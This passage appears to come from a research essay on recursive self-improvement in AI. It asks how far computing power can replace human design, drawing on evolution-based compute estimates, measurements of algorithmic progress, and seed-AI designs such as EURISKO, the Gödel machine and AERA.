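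More compute may still yield little if the search's guide stays the same. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) had language models write programs to solve ARC puzzles, a set of visual reasoning problems. With a single attempt at each puzzle, Claude 4 Sonnet, a mid-2025 model, solved 20.75% and GPT-4.1 solved 8%. Some models were also used to generate and refine thousands of candidate programs, which improved their results dramatically. But the paper notes that such gains typically grow with the logarithm of compute and are limited by the underlying model. The percentages are out of date because later models do far better on these puzzles, but one would expect the logarithmic pattern when a search has a fixed guide. A bad guide can even be worse than none. Orseau and colleagues note that greedy methods can spend an enormous amount of time following a misleading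 clue before they look elsewhere.

If success depends mostly on the guide, much of the seed's sophistication lies in the guide. The guide may be a scoring rule, the structure of a neural network, or training data. Builders need to understand what they write into a scoring rule, but they needn't understand everything in the data. A model trained on human writing learns much about programming and mathematics that its builders never had to work out for themselves. The finished seed can therefore contain far more design than its builders supplied, although someone or something had to produce that design originally.

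### What natural selection shows

Natural selection is the existence proof behind Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence can arise without understanding, and it also shows how much better guided search can do than blind search. A common estimate, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, is that all nervous systems during evolution performed about 10^41 FLOP, or about 2^136. With one trial per operation, blind search could use that much computation to find about 136 bits, or 17 bytes. Evolution found the human genome, which is vastly longer, because selection kept partial successes and built on them.

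The human genome also gives a rough upper bound on the length a seed needs. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Intelligence probably needs less than this, because much of the genome appears to do little, and much of the rest concerns livers, bones and other organs. Compression would reduce the figure further.

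One objection is that a genome does nothing without a cell to read it. A fertilised egg inherits working machinery from the mother. The genome encodes most of the proteins in that machinery, so including the cell might not add much information. But physics and chemistry also carry out many steps that the genome doesn't specify. For example, a protein folds by itself, and a programmer imitating this would need code for it. The same design might therefore take much more than 775 megabytes to express as software.

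The genome can't specify an adult brain's connections individually. There are something like 10^14 of them, and even at one bit each they would hold about 16,000 times as much information as the genome. People acquire much of what they know from experience and from other people, and a child who never learned a language would not become an AI researcher. This doesn't undermine the bound on the starting program, since a seed is also supposed to develop, but the seed may need a rich environment, a long education and the accumulated knowledge of a civilisation, none of which is included in the genome's 775 megabytes.

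Hutter raised the more fundamental worry that a very short seed program, even a cleverly designed one, might take too long to evolve into something intelligent. Evolution did an enormous amount of computation, and our genes may store results that no short program could reproduce quickly. Builders could copy the missing information from biology, but then the intelligence would no longer come from a short program.

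### What would it cost to rerun evolution?

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They supposed that about 10^25 neurons, mostly in insects and other small animals, exist at any time, and that a computer has to simulate a billion years of their activity in one year. This would take 10^37 FLOP/s with a very simple neuron model that needs 1,000 FLOP/s, and about 10^44 FLOP/s with highly detailed models. Their full range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP over the year. The lower end allows less than one operation per neuron per simulated second, so it would require a simulation that treats whole groups of neurons very abstractly.

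Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a given time together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Over roughly a billion years, this adds up to about 10^41 FLOP. She used this total as one of several benchmarks for the compute needed to train a transformative AI and gave it a weight of 10%. Her lowest benchmark started from the computation one human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP. These two figures differ by 17 orders of magnitude, so the estimate depends heavily on how much of evolution the builders have to repeat.

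The cluster from the earlier example would need about three trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP. Engineers might need less computation than evolution did. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, so much of its computation went into animals that were under little pressure to become smarter. Engineers could reward intelligence directly and avoid waiting for each generation to mature. But both estimates cover mainly the nervous systems. If a computer also had to simulate bodies and a detailed environment, it could need far more computation.

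A selection effect also makes it hard to infer from our own existence how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution. Every observer who considers the question will be on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if almost every other planet with life failed to produce any, so we can't tell from our own case how often evolution succeeds. If only one in a trillion planets with life produces intelligence, the expected computing power needed to repeat evolution without knowing how to avoid the failures is a trillion times the amount needed for one planet.

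Shulman and Bostrom discuss evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and we would exist whether or not they had. This suggests that going from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals isn't extraordinarily improbable. It is much weaker evidence about earlier steps, such as the origin of complex cells, or about the later step to human language and technology. The conclusion also depends on how one should reason from one's own existence. Under the "self-indication assumption", your existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers, which favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this assumption.

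Yudkowsky objected in 2021 to using biological quantities to predict when AI will arrive. His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second and expected strong AI around 2010. Moravec was nearly right about when supercomputers would become that powerful, but strong AI didn't arrive with them. Yudkowsky's explanation, as in his earlier work, is that the compute required depends on what the builders understand, in a way nobody knows. Since engineers would use computation very differently from brains or evolution, he sees no reason why they should need similar amounts of it.

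This objection is strong against treating 10^41 FLOP as a best guess but weaker against treating it as an upper bound, because additional knowledge should only reduce the amount needed. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the framework was more useful for bounding when AI might arrive than for identifying a date. Cotra's model also includes algorithmic improvements, which reduce the requirement over time. Neither point solves the selection problem, so even the upper bound assumes that evolution on Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky. If that assumption holds, compute can replace nearly all understanding of how intelligence works, but only in quantities far beyond what any existing computer can provide.

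### Does exponential difficulty rule out powerful AI?

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that steeply rising difficulty would stop a self-improving AI. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI. If the difficulty grows exponentially, the AI would do even worse.

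The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an AI could at least copy itself, so it makes little sense to predict that its best successor would be less intelligent. He also argues that results about exponential difficulty usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in the worst case. Yet people have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly and found a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An AI might need only approximate solutions to typical problems.

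Branwen adds that practical effects can be large even when returns diminish steeply. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. He reckons that the gain in intelligence per neuron was small but enough for people to take over most of the planet. Small advantages can also accumulate. If a chess program has a 94% chance of winning each game, it will win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Naam's calculation assumes a fixed amount of computation, although a capable AI might obtain thousands or millions of times more.

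These replies convincingly answer the claim that computational complexity keeps AI close to human ability, but they give less support to the idea that a self-improving AI could start as a crude program. Most of Branwen's ways around exponential difficulty, such as using approximations and specialising in the problems that actually occur, require better methods, which a person or program has to find. Adding hardware doesn't require better methods, but if each step in intelligence doubles the computation needed, a millionfold increase allows only about 20 steps. Those 20 steps could matter enormously to an AI that is already good at research and still leave a much weaker one short of the self-improvement threshold.

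## In practice, has computing power replaced human design in AI?

Computers have become vastly faster since researchers wrote the first AI programs, and there is a long record of what happened to programs that play chess, recognise speech or write text as hardware improved. None of these programs was a seed AI, but the record is the closest thing anyone has to a measurement of how far hardware can replace human design.

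### From hand-written rules to learned ones

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) described one such change in robot vision while it was happening. At 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), the best results came from hand-crafted programs that wasted almost no computation. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses. This involved more adjustable numbers than programmers could manage, and learning procedures set them better than people did.

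Programs that read printed text also moved from hand-built parts to learned ones. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, good programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from data. In speech recognition, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II of 1992 learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings. Moravec also noted that robot programs had grown from a few hundred thousand bytes of precise hand-coding to tens of millions of bytes, most of them learned.

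Two decades later, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton drew a general rule from such cases in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI programs, which helps at first, but progress levels off and the breakthrough eventually comes from people who scale up search and learning instead. He attributed this to the length of research projects. The available computing power hardly changes over a few years, so adding knowledge looks like the only way to improve, but over a slightly longer period computing becomes so much cheaper that the added knowledge stops mattering.

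His first example is chess. The program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of the many researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

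These cases are good evidence that computation can replace knowledge of a particular subject. But success in them is easy to score, since a chess program wins or loses and a transcript can be compared with what the speaker said. A seed AI needs a score for how good it is at improving AI, which is much harder to obtain. Sutton also gives examples rather than a survey, so his essay can't show how often extra computation brought no progress.

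### The design inside learning systems

Critics of Sutton's essay, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), argue that learning systems still contain a great deal of human design. Sutton's own examples partly support them. Moravec estimated that the 1997 chess machine had only about a thousand MIPS of general-purpose power but processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS could have. Its engineers had gained that factor of about 3,000 by designing chips for chess. The vision networks that Sutton praises use convolution, which applies the same detector at every position in an image and so builds in the knowledge that moving an object doesn't change what it is.

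Sutton would accept some of this, because he wants people to build general methods of discovery into AI, but not the discoveries themselves. So the two sides disagree partly about how much design a general method needs, which neither measured.

A single large language model can translate and do chemistry, though programmers write almost nothing specific to either. But much human effort now goes into the training data. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned mainly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, so thousands of people had in effect selected its training data. By 2025, data curators were training separate classifiers to predict which documents would improve a model.

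Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better model designs. They trained small models on combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the newest data and design reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well short of the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains. They caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text along with good.

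Sutton wanted AI agents that can discover things, not ones that "contain what we have discovered". Language models fit that description poorly, because much of what they contain comes from human writing. More computing power has saved programmers from having to write that knowledge as rules, but people still had to discover it.

### Where better algorithms did more than faster machines

Other evidence suggests that hardware often helps less than Sutton's examples imply. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg reviewed the question for a 2010 conference talk. In his summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg calls the link between hardware and AI performance "pretty weak" in many domains, with exceptions including chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in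 computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had improved far less.

One view is that progress in AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten.

The summary doesn't give figures for each domain, and it predates the success of large neural networks. Those networks later made some of their most striking gains in text and vision, two of the summary's exceptions. The weak link of 2010 may therefore have partly reflected a lack of methods that could use the hardware. That would fit Sutton's account too, because in his examples the extra computation helped only after someone found a way to use it.

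The production-planning benchmark from the first section allows a cleaner comparison. The problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Hardware contributed a 1,000-fold gain and algorithms a 43,000-fold gain. The presidential council's report, *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), cites the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel for these figures.

The 1988 algorithm would have taken about a month on 2003 processors, and the 2003 algorithm about 17 hours on 1988 processors. If processors had kept improving at the same rate, faster hardware alone would have cut the 1988 algorithm's time to one minute by about 2026.

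Grötschel also reports a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2008 for a related kind of problem, so the benchmark is not entirely unusual. But both kinds of problem have definite answers, so only the time taken to solve them matters. According to the report, progress in speech recognition, translation and chess is harder to quantify because the quality of the results improved along with the speed.

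### How quickly do AI methods become more efficient?

Algorithmic efficiency for trained models is usually measured by how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. In the best-known estimate, from a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues found that this requirement fell by a factor of about 3 each year for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls 243-fold in five years, so a result that takes a cluster three months of training would take the same cluster about nine hours five years later.

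*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) sets this figure beside two others, a guess of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimate of 3 times a year from the falling price of open models. Newer estimates are often higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about 6 times a year. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 2.65. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

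C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The value of *k* was estimated from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation share methods and data but differ in how much compute they used. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

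This figure depends heavily on *k*. If compute helps less, more of the observed progress must come from better methods. The three LLaMA generations give central estimates of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, with a full range of 1 to 50.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much extra compute would be needed to replace better software. GPT-5 is 1.05 units more capable than GPT-4. With no improvement in methods or data, that gain would take about 500 times as much compute if *k* is 0.168, and about 6,000 times as much at the lowest of the three values of *k*. In Ho and colleagues' data, the most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year. Better software would have supplied about 0.3 of those units, or a little over half, even if compute had stayed fixed. In the planning benchmark, algorithms supplied about 60% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, so the two very different records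 agree fairly well, though *k* is uncertain enough that the agreement could be luck.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper's overall forecast for the following year was a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

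Ho has since reviewed the field in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. His best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table shows what each rate would imply if it lasted five years.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Fall over five years | Time for a run that now takes three months |
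|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 times | 243 times | 9 hours |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 7,776 times | 17 minutes |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10 times | 100,000 times | 78 seconds |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1 million times | 7 seconds |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 778 million times | 0.01 seconds |

The last rows are implausible as five-year forecasts, and nobody has offered them as forecasts, but they show how much a forecast depends on choosing the right estimate.

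### Why are the estimates so far apart?

The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up, which means repeating a result that somebody has already achieved. Later developers know that the result is possible, and they can train a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT while using 3% of the compute, not counting the compute that went into BERT itself. The catch-up rate matters to whoever wants to build the second seed AI, but the slower rate at the frontier matters more to the builders of the first, because they would have no finished one to copy.

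The 2024 estimate also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. More recent models are then trained to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, this is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but each answer then takes much more computation. In a study that counts only training compute, the effect of this extra computation can look like the effect of a better algorithm.

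The estimates are also noisy. Ho points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or about 244 million times. MIRI's own lines range from about 2 times a year at one level of capability to 30,000 at another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic blamed the high average on two models that had used a lot of compute inefficiently. The author removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated real progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

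The lower estimates have problems too. Ho's 2024 paper assumed every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the result much too high or much too low, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Gains that need a large computer

Most of these studies assume that doubling a method's efficiency is worth the same as doubling the hardware, whether the computer is large or small. This assumption already makes hardware and better software substitutes, so the studies can't provide evidence that hardware can replace design.

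Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the 2024 paper's finding that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible. They switched individual improvements on and off in small models. Most improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together they improved it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested inventions, the total gain on small models stayed below a factor of 100.

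They then compared how the LSTM, a standard design for language before 2017, and the transformer, which underlies today's language models, respond to more compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which also helps more at large scale, added a factor of 3.7, and all other changes together added only 2.6. Their total is a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, and on a logarithmic scale 88% of it comes from the two changes that depend on scale.

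The advantage grows with compute when the new method's error falls faster than the old method's. Suppose the old method's error is proportional to C^(−α), where *C* is compute, and the new method's error is proportional to C^(−β), with β greater than α. The new method then needs less compute than the old one to reach the same error, by a factor that grows as C^(1 − α/β), where *C* is the old method's compute. If β is 1.5 times α, a thousandfold increase in compute makes the new method's advantage ten times larger. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) likewise describes scale-dependent progress as a steeper exponent that gives a bigger multiplier to models with more compute.

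If this is right, compute and design complement each other. A transformer has only a modest advantage over an LSTM on a small computer, but on a huge computer an LSTM wastes most of the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that with just 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. These measurements support the idea, suggested earlier by the examples of Cyc and the human brain, that the crudest seed AIs would gain least from spare hardware.

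A builder who knew none of the many small refinements made to the transformer since 2017 could make up for them with less than ten times the hardware. A builder who didn't know about the transformer itself would have needed hundreds of times as much by 2023, and that multiple would grow with scale. Hardware therefore seems able to replace a lot of minor engineering but not the few major ideas. Those ideas needn't make the program long, since a transformer takes relatively little code.

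It seems premature to treat the case against a simple multiplier as conclusive, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* does. The paper also considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms bring no further benefit until there is enough training compute to use them. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the estimates for the largest models extend the trend across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. In the year before Ho's review, AI capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

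However, the experiments on data give some support to the idea of a partnership. Patel and Han argue that model research was valuable mainly because it made more compute usable. Very large training runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many inventions that save little compute on a small model prevent these failures on a big one. Without them, a builder with a hundred times the hardware might be unable to train a model a hundred times as large.

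The scale of experiments also affects whether researchers find good ideas. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some compute-dependent innovations help little in small experiments or even hurt performance. Conversely, a researcher who worked on GPT-4.5 has described many ideas that look good on small models and fail on large ones. A project that can run only small experiments may therefore reject the idea it needs after testing it.

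## What did designs built around a particular architecture require?

Some researchers hoped to find an internal organisation that would let a program improve itself on whatever hardware it had. The builders of such an architecture-specific design have to work out in advance how the program will represent and change its own parts, because its self-improvement depends on this. Of the four well-documented designs, two became working programs, and neither came near the self-improvement threshold.

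### EURISKO and rules that rewrite rules

Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, wrote AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics. AM stored concepts as short pieces of Lisp code and made new concepts by altering old ones. It chose what to try using 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It eventually ran out of useful things to do, apparently because it couldn't find new heuristics for the fields it had uncovered. *EURISKO* (Lenat 1983) describes a successor that could also discover heuristics.

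EURISKO picked a promising task from its lists, ran the heuristics that seemed relevant, and recorded how long they took and whether they helped. It stored heuristics in the same format as everything else, so a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify heuristics, including itself.

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship had about 50 parameters with about 10 possible values each, which allowed roughly 10^50 designs, so Lenat expected both systematic and random search to fail. He added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and tried to turn the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. It won the national tournament in 1981 with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with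 many small weapons, while most human players entered about 20 huge ships. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

EURISKO used 1,300 hours of computer time on this. After every 12 hours or so, Lenat removed the heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won without the other. Many of the discoveries were loopholes in the game. For example, the first hit on a crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99.

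It was less successful at improving its own heuristics. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, or about one every 45 hours, and none was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

Lenat traced the difficulty to representation. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the Lisp code for a useful mathematical concept often produces another useful concept. But the same kind of change to a heuristic written in Lisp almost always produced a useless rule. He therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots, for its conditions, actions and other properties, so that changing one slot usually produced a rule that at least made sense. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, concluded more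 generally that representation has a crucial role in forming theories. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, likewise concluded from EURISKO that a discovery program needs a close match between the form of its representations and their meaning.

In a guided search, a good representation makes the next candidate more likely to be worth testing. But a representation that suits a field may not suit the new concepts a program discovers there, so a program that keeps improving has to keep redesigning the language in which it represents concepts. EURISKO invented seven useful new types of slot while working on mathematics, but most of its language came from Lenat.

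EURISKO also stored its own control procedure in a form it could edit. Lenat had hoped it would make meaningful changes, but its changes always introduced bugs, which he blamed partly on its poor grasp of programming. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that EURISKO's main acknowledged weakness was that it could not program new domains, and he took this as a precedent for a seed AI getting stuck on its own architecture.

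Faster hardware would have let EURISKO run more simulated battles and test more rules. With a million times as much computing power, which nobody tried giving it, it might even have found a control procedure that worked. But its most general methods, such as generating candidates at random and testing them, rarely produced anything useful. Lenat found it more efficient to write a specific heuristic for a new situation than to let the program follow a very general one, which suggests that matching his knowledge would have taken a lot of computer time.

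### Yudkowsky's five levels

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) thought EURISKO's results might be mildly exaggerated but admired its self-modifying heuristics. He was surprised that hardly anyone had reused them, and guessed that researchers reuse methods they can program in an afternoon, whereas EURISKO was far too complex. He also thought AI had suffered from "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence.

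His own design has five levels. The lowest is ordinary code, and the next is sensory modalities, which turn raw input into structured perceptions, as the visual cortex does. An AI could have a modality for code and perceive programs as directly as people perceive shapes. Concepts are reusable patterns drawn from perceptions, thoughts combine concepts to describe a particular situation, and deliberation is a sequence of thoughts aimed at solving a problem.

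According to the paper, these levels depend on one another much as organs do, so a mind missing one would fail, as an animal without a heart would. The seed could therefore be "primitive" in the sense of very stupid, but it couldn't be architecturally simple. Yudkowsky expected the right subsystems, even in crude form, to work together as a "complete but imbecilic mind" that could help build the rest.

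If Yudkowsky was right about this, it would be a serious problem for brute force. In his example, an eye needs five independent genes, each present in 20% of a population, so only one animal in 3,125 would have the whole eye. A search for a mind would face similar odds at each step where several parts are useless until all of them are present, and finding all but one would give no sign of progress. He thought human designers could do better than evolution here because they can plan several changes at once.

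The design passes through four epochs of self-improvement. In the first, the AI has a fixed set of routines, like an optimising compiler, and stops when it has used them up. In the second, it looks for improvements with something like a classical search tree. More computing power can find more improvements, but the computing power needed grows exponentially while the gains grow linearly, and some kinds of improvement remain out of reach however much it uses. In the third, the AI is a good enough programmer that it always has many small improvements to make, but only its human programmers can open up new kinds. In the fourth, the AI's own changes sometimes open up new kinds too.

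The AI could plausibly cross the self-improvement threshold without human help only in the fourth epoch. Yudkowsky therefore regarded recursive self-improvement as a result of building a seed AI, and warned against treating it as an easy way to get one. He gave hardware a smaller role here than in his 1998 essay, where raw computing power might matter as much as architecture.

Nobody built the design, and later AI fits it poorly. Large language models mostly repeat one simple block many times, and the same training procedure sets the weights in every block. Training may produce specialised subsystems that depend on one another, so Yudkowsky could still be right that intelligence is complex. But he was apparently wrong that the builders had to design this complexity themselves. Several early language models also learned a wide range of abilities from text alone, although he had considered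 intelligence without senses a bad approach.

### The Gödel machine

A program that rewrites itself risks making itself worse. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* calls this the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement.

The seed contains an ordinary problem solver, which can be quite bad, and a program that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms, the statements from which proofs start. These describe the hardware, the seed's own code, what the builders know about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes, for example by expected future reward. The machine then works as follows:

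1. The solver gets on with its task while the proof searcher runs many short programs, called proof techniques. Each can write a candidate rewrite and a proof about it.
2. The searcher checks whether any proof shows that switching to the candidate at a stated time has higher expected utility than continuing with the present code.
3. If it finds such a proof before the stated time, the machine switches. The new code can replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

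If the machine keeps its present code, it also keeps searching for better rewrites, so a valid proof shows that switching now is better than waiting for whatever the search would find later. Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal". The proof must also account for how the change will affect later changes, so the machine can't adopt a rewrite that, by its own calculations, would leave it worse off in the long run.

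The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it evaluates every change by the utility function the builders supplied. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a Gödel machine may prove that a harmful change is good. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve, because the machine may never find a proof that a change is worth making.

Schmidhuber's proof searcher is a version of Levin search, so its search time also grows exponentially with the length of the technique it is looking for. If techniques are written in a language with 50 instructions, finding one that is 20 instructions long takes about 50^20, or 10^34, times as long as running it. A trillion times as much hardware would let the searcher find techniques only about seven instructions longer.

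Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine, unlike Levin's and Hutter's algorithms, can improve its own search. He estimates that those algorithms are typically slower than necessary by a factor of far more than 10^1000, a slowdown they can never remove. A Gödel machine might find a short proof that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the moment it takes to make the change. It might even prove that it should spend 10 years of a 100-year life building faster computers. But the original searcher has to find the first useful proof, before any improvement has made the search faster.

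Many useful improvements may have no proof that a Gödel machine can find. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, people can't do much either, but this seems wrong as a description of AI research. Engineers replaced the LSTM with the transformer because it did better in experiments, and nobody first proved that it would. A Gödel machine can use observations in its proofs and reason about probabilities, so it could in principle justify the same change. But its builders would first have to write axioms for how well experiments on a small model predict the behavior of a large one, which researchers don't know.

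Schmidhuber ends by asking which theorems the builders should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove them from scratch. In effect, he is asking how much more design the seed needs. According to a 2013 report he co-wrote, the builders need either very powerful axioms, which require "tremendous foresight", or a search that probably takes too much computation to carry out. No Gödel machine existed at that time. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the idea as a theoretical endpoint that came decades before any system could plausibly attempt it. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is named after the idea but tests its changes instead of proving that they are improvements.

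### AERA and learning from surprises

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) also describes a working alternative called AERA, an architecture that starts from a small hand-written seed and keeps whatever changes work. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) reports that Nivel and Thórisson considered experiment the only tractable way for a program to reprogram itself.

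AERA's knowledge consists of many small models, each of which predicts that one kind of event will follow another. When a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly, the program guesses which recent event was responsible and makes a new model from that guess. The new model has little influence until some of its predictions come true, and the program deletes any model that keeps failing. A bad change therefore does little harm, and the program doesn't need to prove anything in advance.

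The team tested a prototype on conversation. Its seed included commands such as moving and grabbing, their effects, categories for what it perceived, and a few goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you". The prototype watched two of its developers, who appeared as figures in a virtual room, and then took the place of one.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. The prototype watched for about 2.5 minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, before it could play either role. The second experiment was an interview about recycling with a vocabulary of 100 words, and the seed contained no grammar. This time the prototype watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns. The team inspected videos from both experiments and found no errors by the prototype. When an interviewee deliberately took too long over the first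 questions, the prototype interrupted to keep the interview on time, though it had seen interruptions only near the end.

These are impressive results for such a small seed, but the developers provided the conversations, took part in the tests and judged the results. The seed also looks smaller than it is, because separate programs recognised speech and analysed tone of voice, and the architecture supplied the methods for reasoning, scheduling and building models. The only numerical relationships those methods could learn were simple linear formulas from a handful of templates.

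The experiments also show less self-improvement than the report's title suggests. The prototype's earlier learning affected which events it paid attention to, and so could help later learning, but the prototype didn't redesign its learning method. The team had built a way for AERA to model its own reasoning and adjust how it used its resources, but they didn't use it in the demonstration. They also prevented the program from rewriting its motivations, to keep it within the limits they had set.

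AERA's design assumes that it will never have enough time or memory. It ranks its possible computations and drops the least important, so more hardware would let it consider more events and keep more models. But the second task required about 480 times as much observation as the first, and the prototype received it in real time as the developers talked, so a faster processor would not have shortened it. The prototype also learned only from surprises and had no curiosity, so it couldn't design an experiment to get the information it lacked. A seed AI that worked like this might have to wait for experience however much computing power it had.

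### Comparing the designs with brute force

| Design | What the seed contains | What hardware contributes | Likely bottleneck | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search | A test and a short search program | Almost everything, at about one bit of design per doubling | Exponential search time | Mathematical proofs |
| EURISKO | Editable heuristics and hand-entered concepts for each subject | More simulations and more variants tested | New representations and its own control code | Two tournament wins with Lenat's help, and 11 valuable heuristics in mathematics |
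| Yudkowsky's five levels | Crude subsystems designed to work together | Small gains until the AI is a good programmer | Understanding its own architecture | None, since nobody built it |
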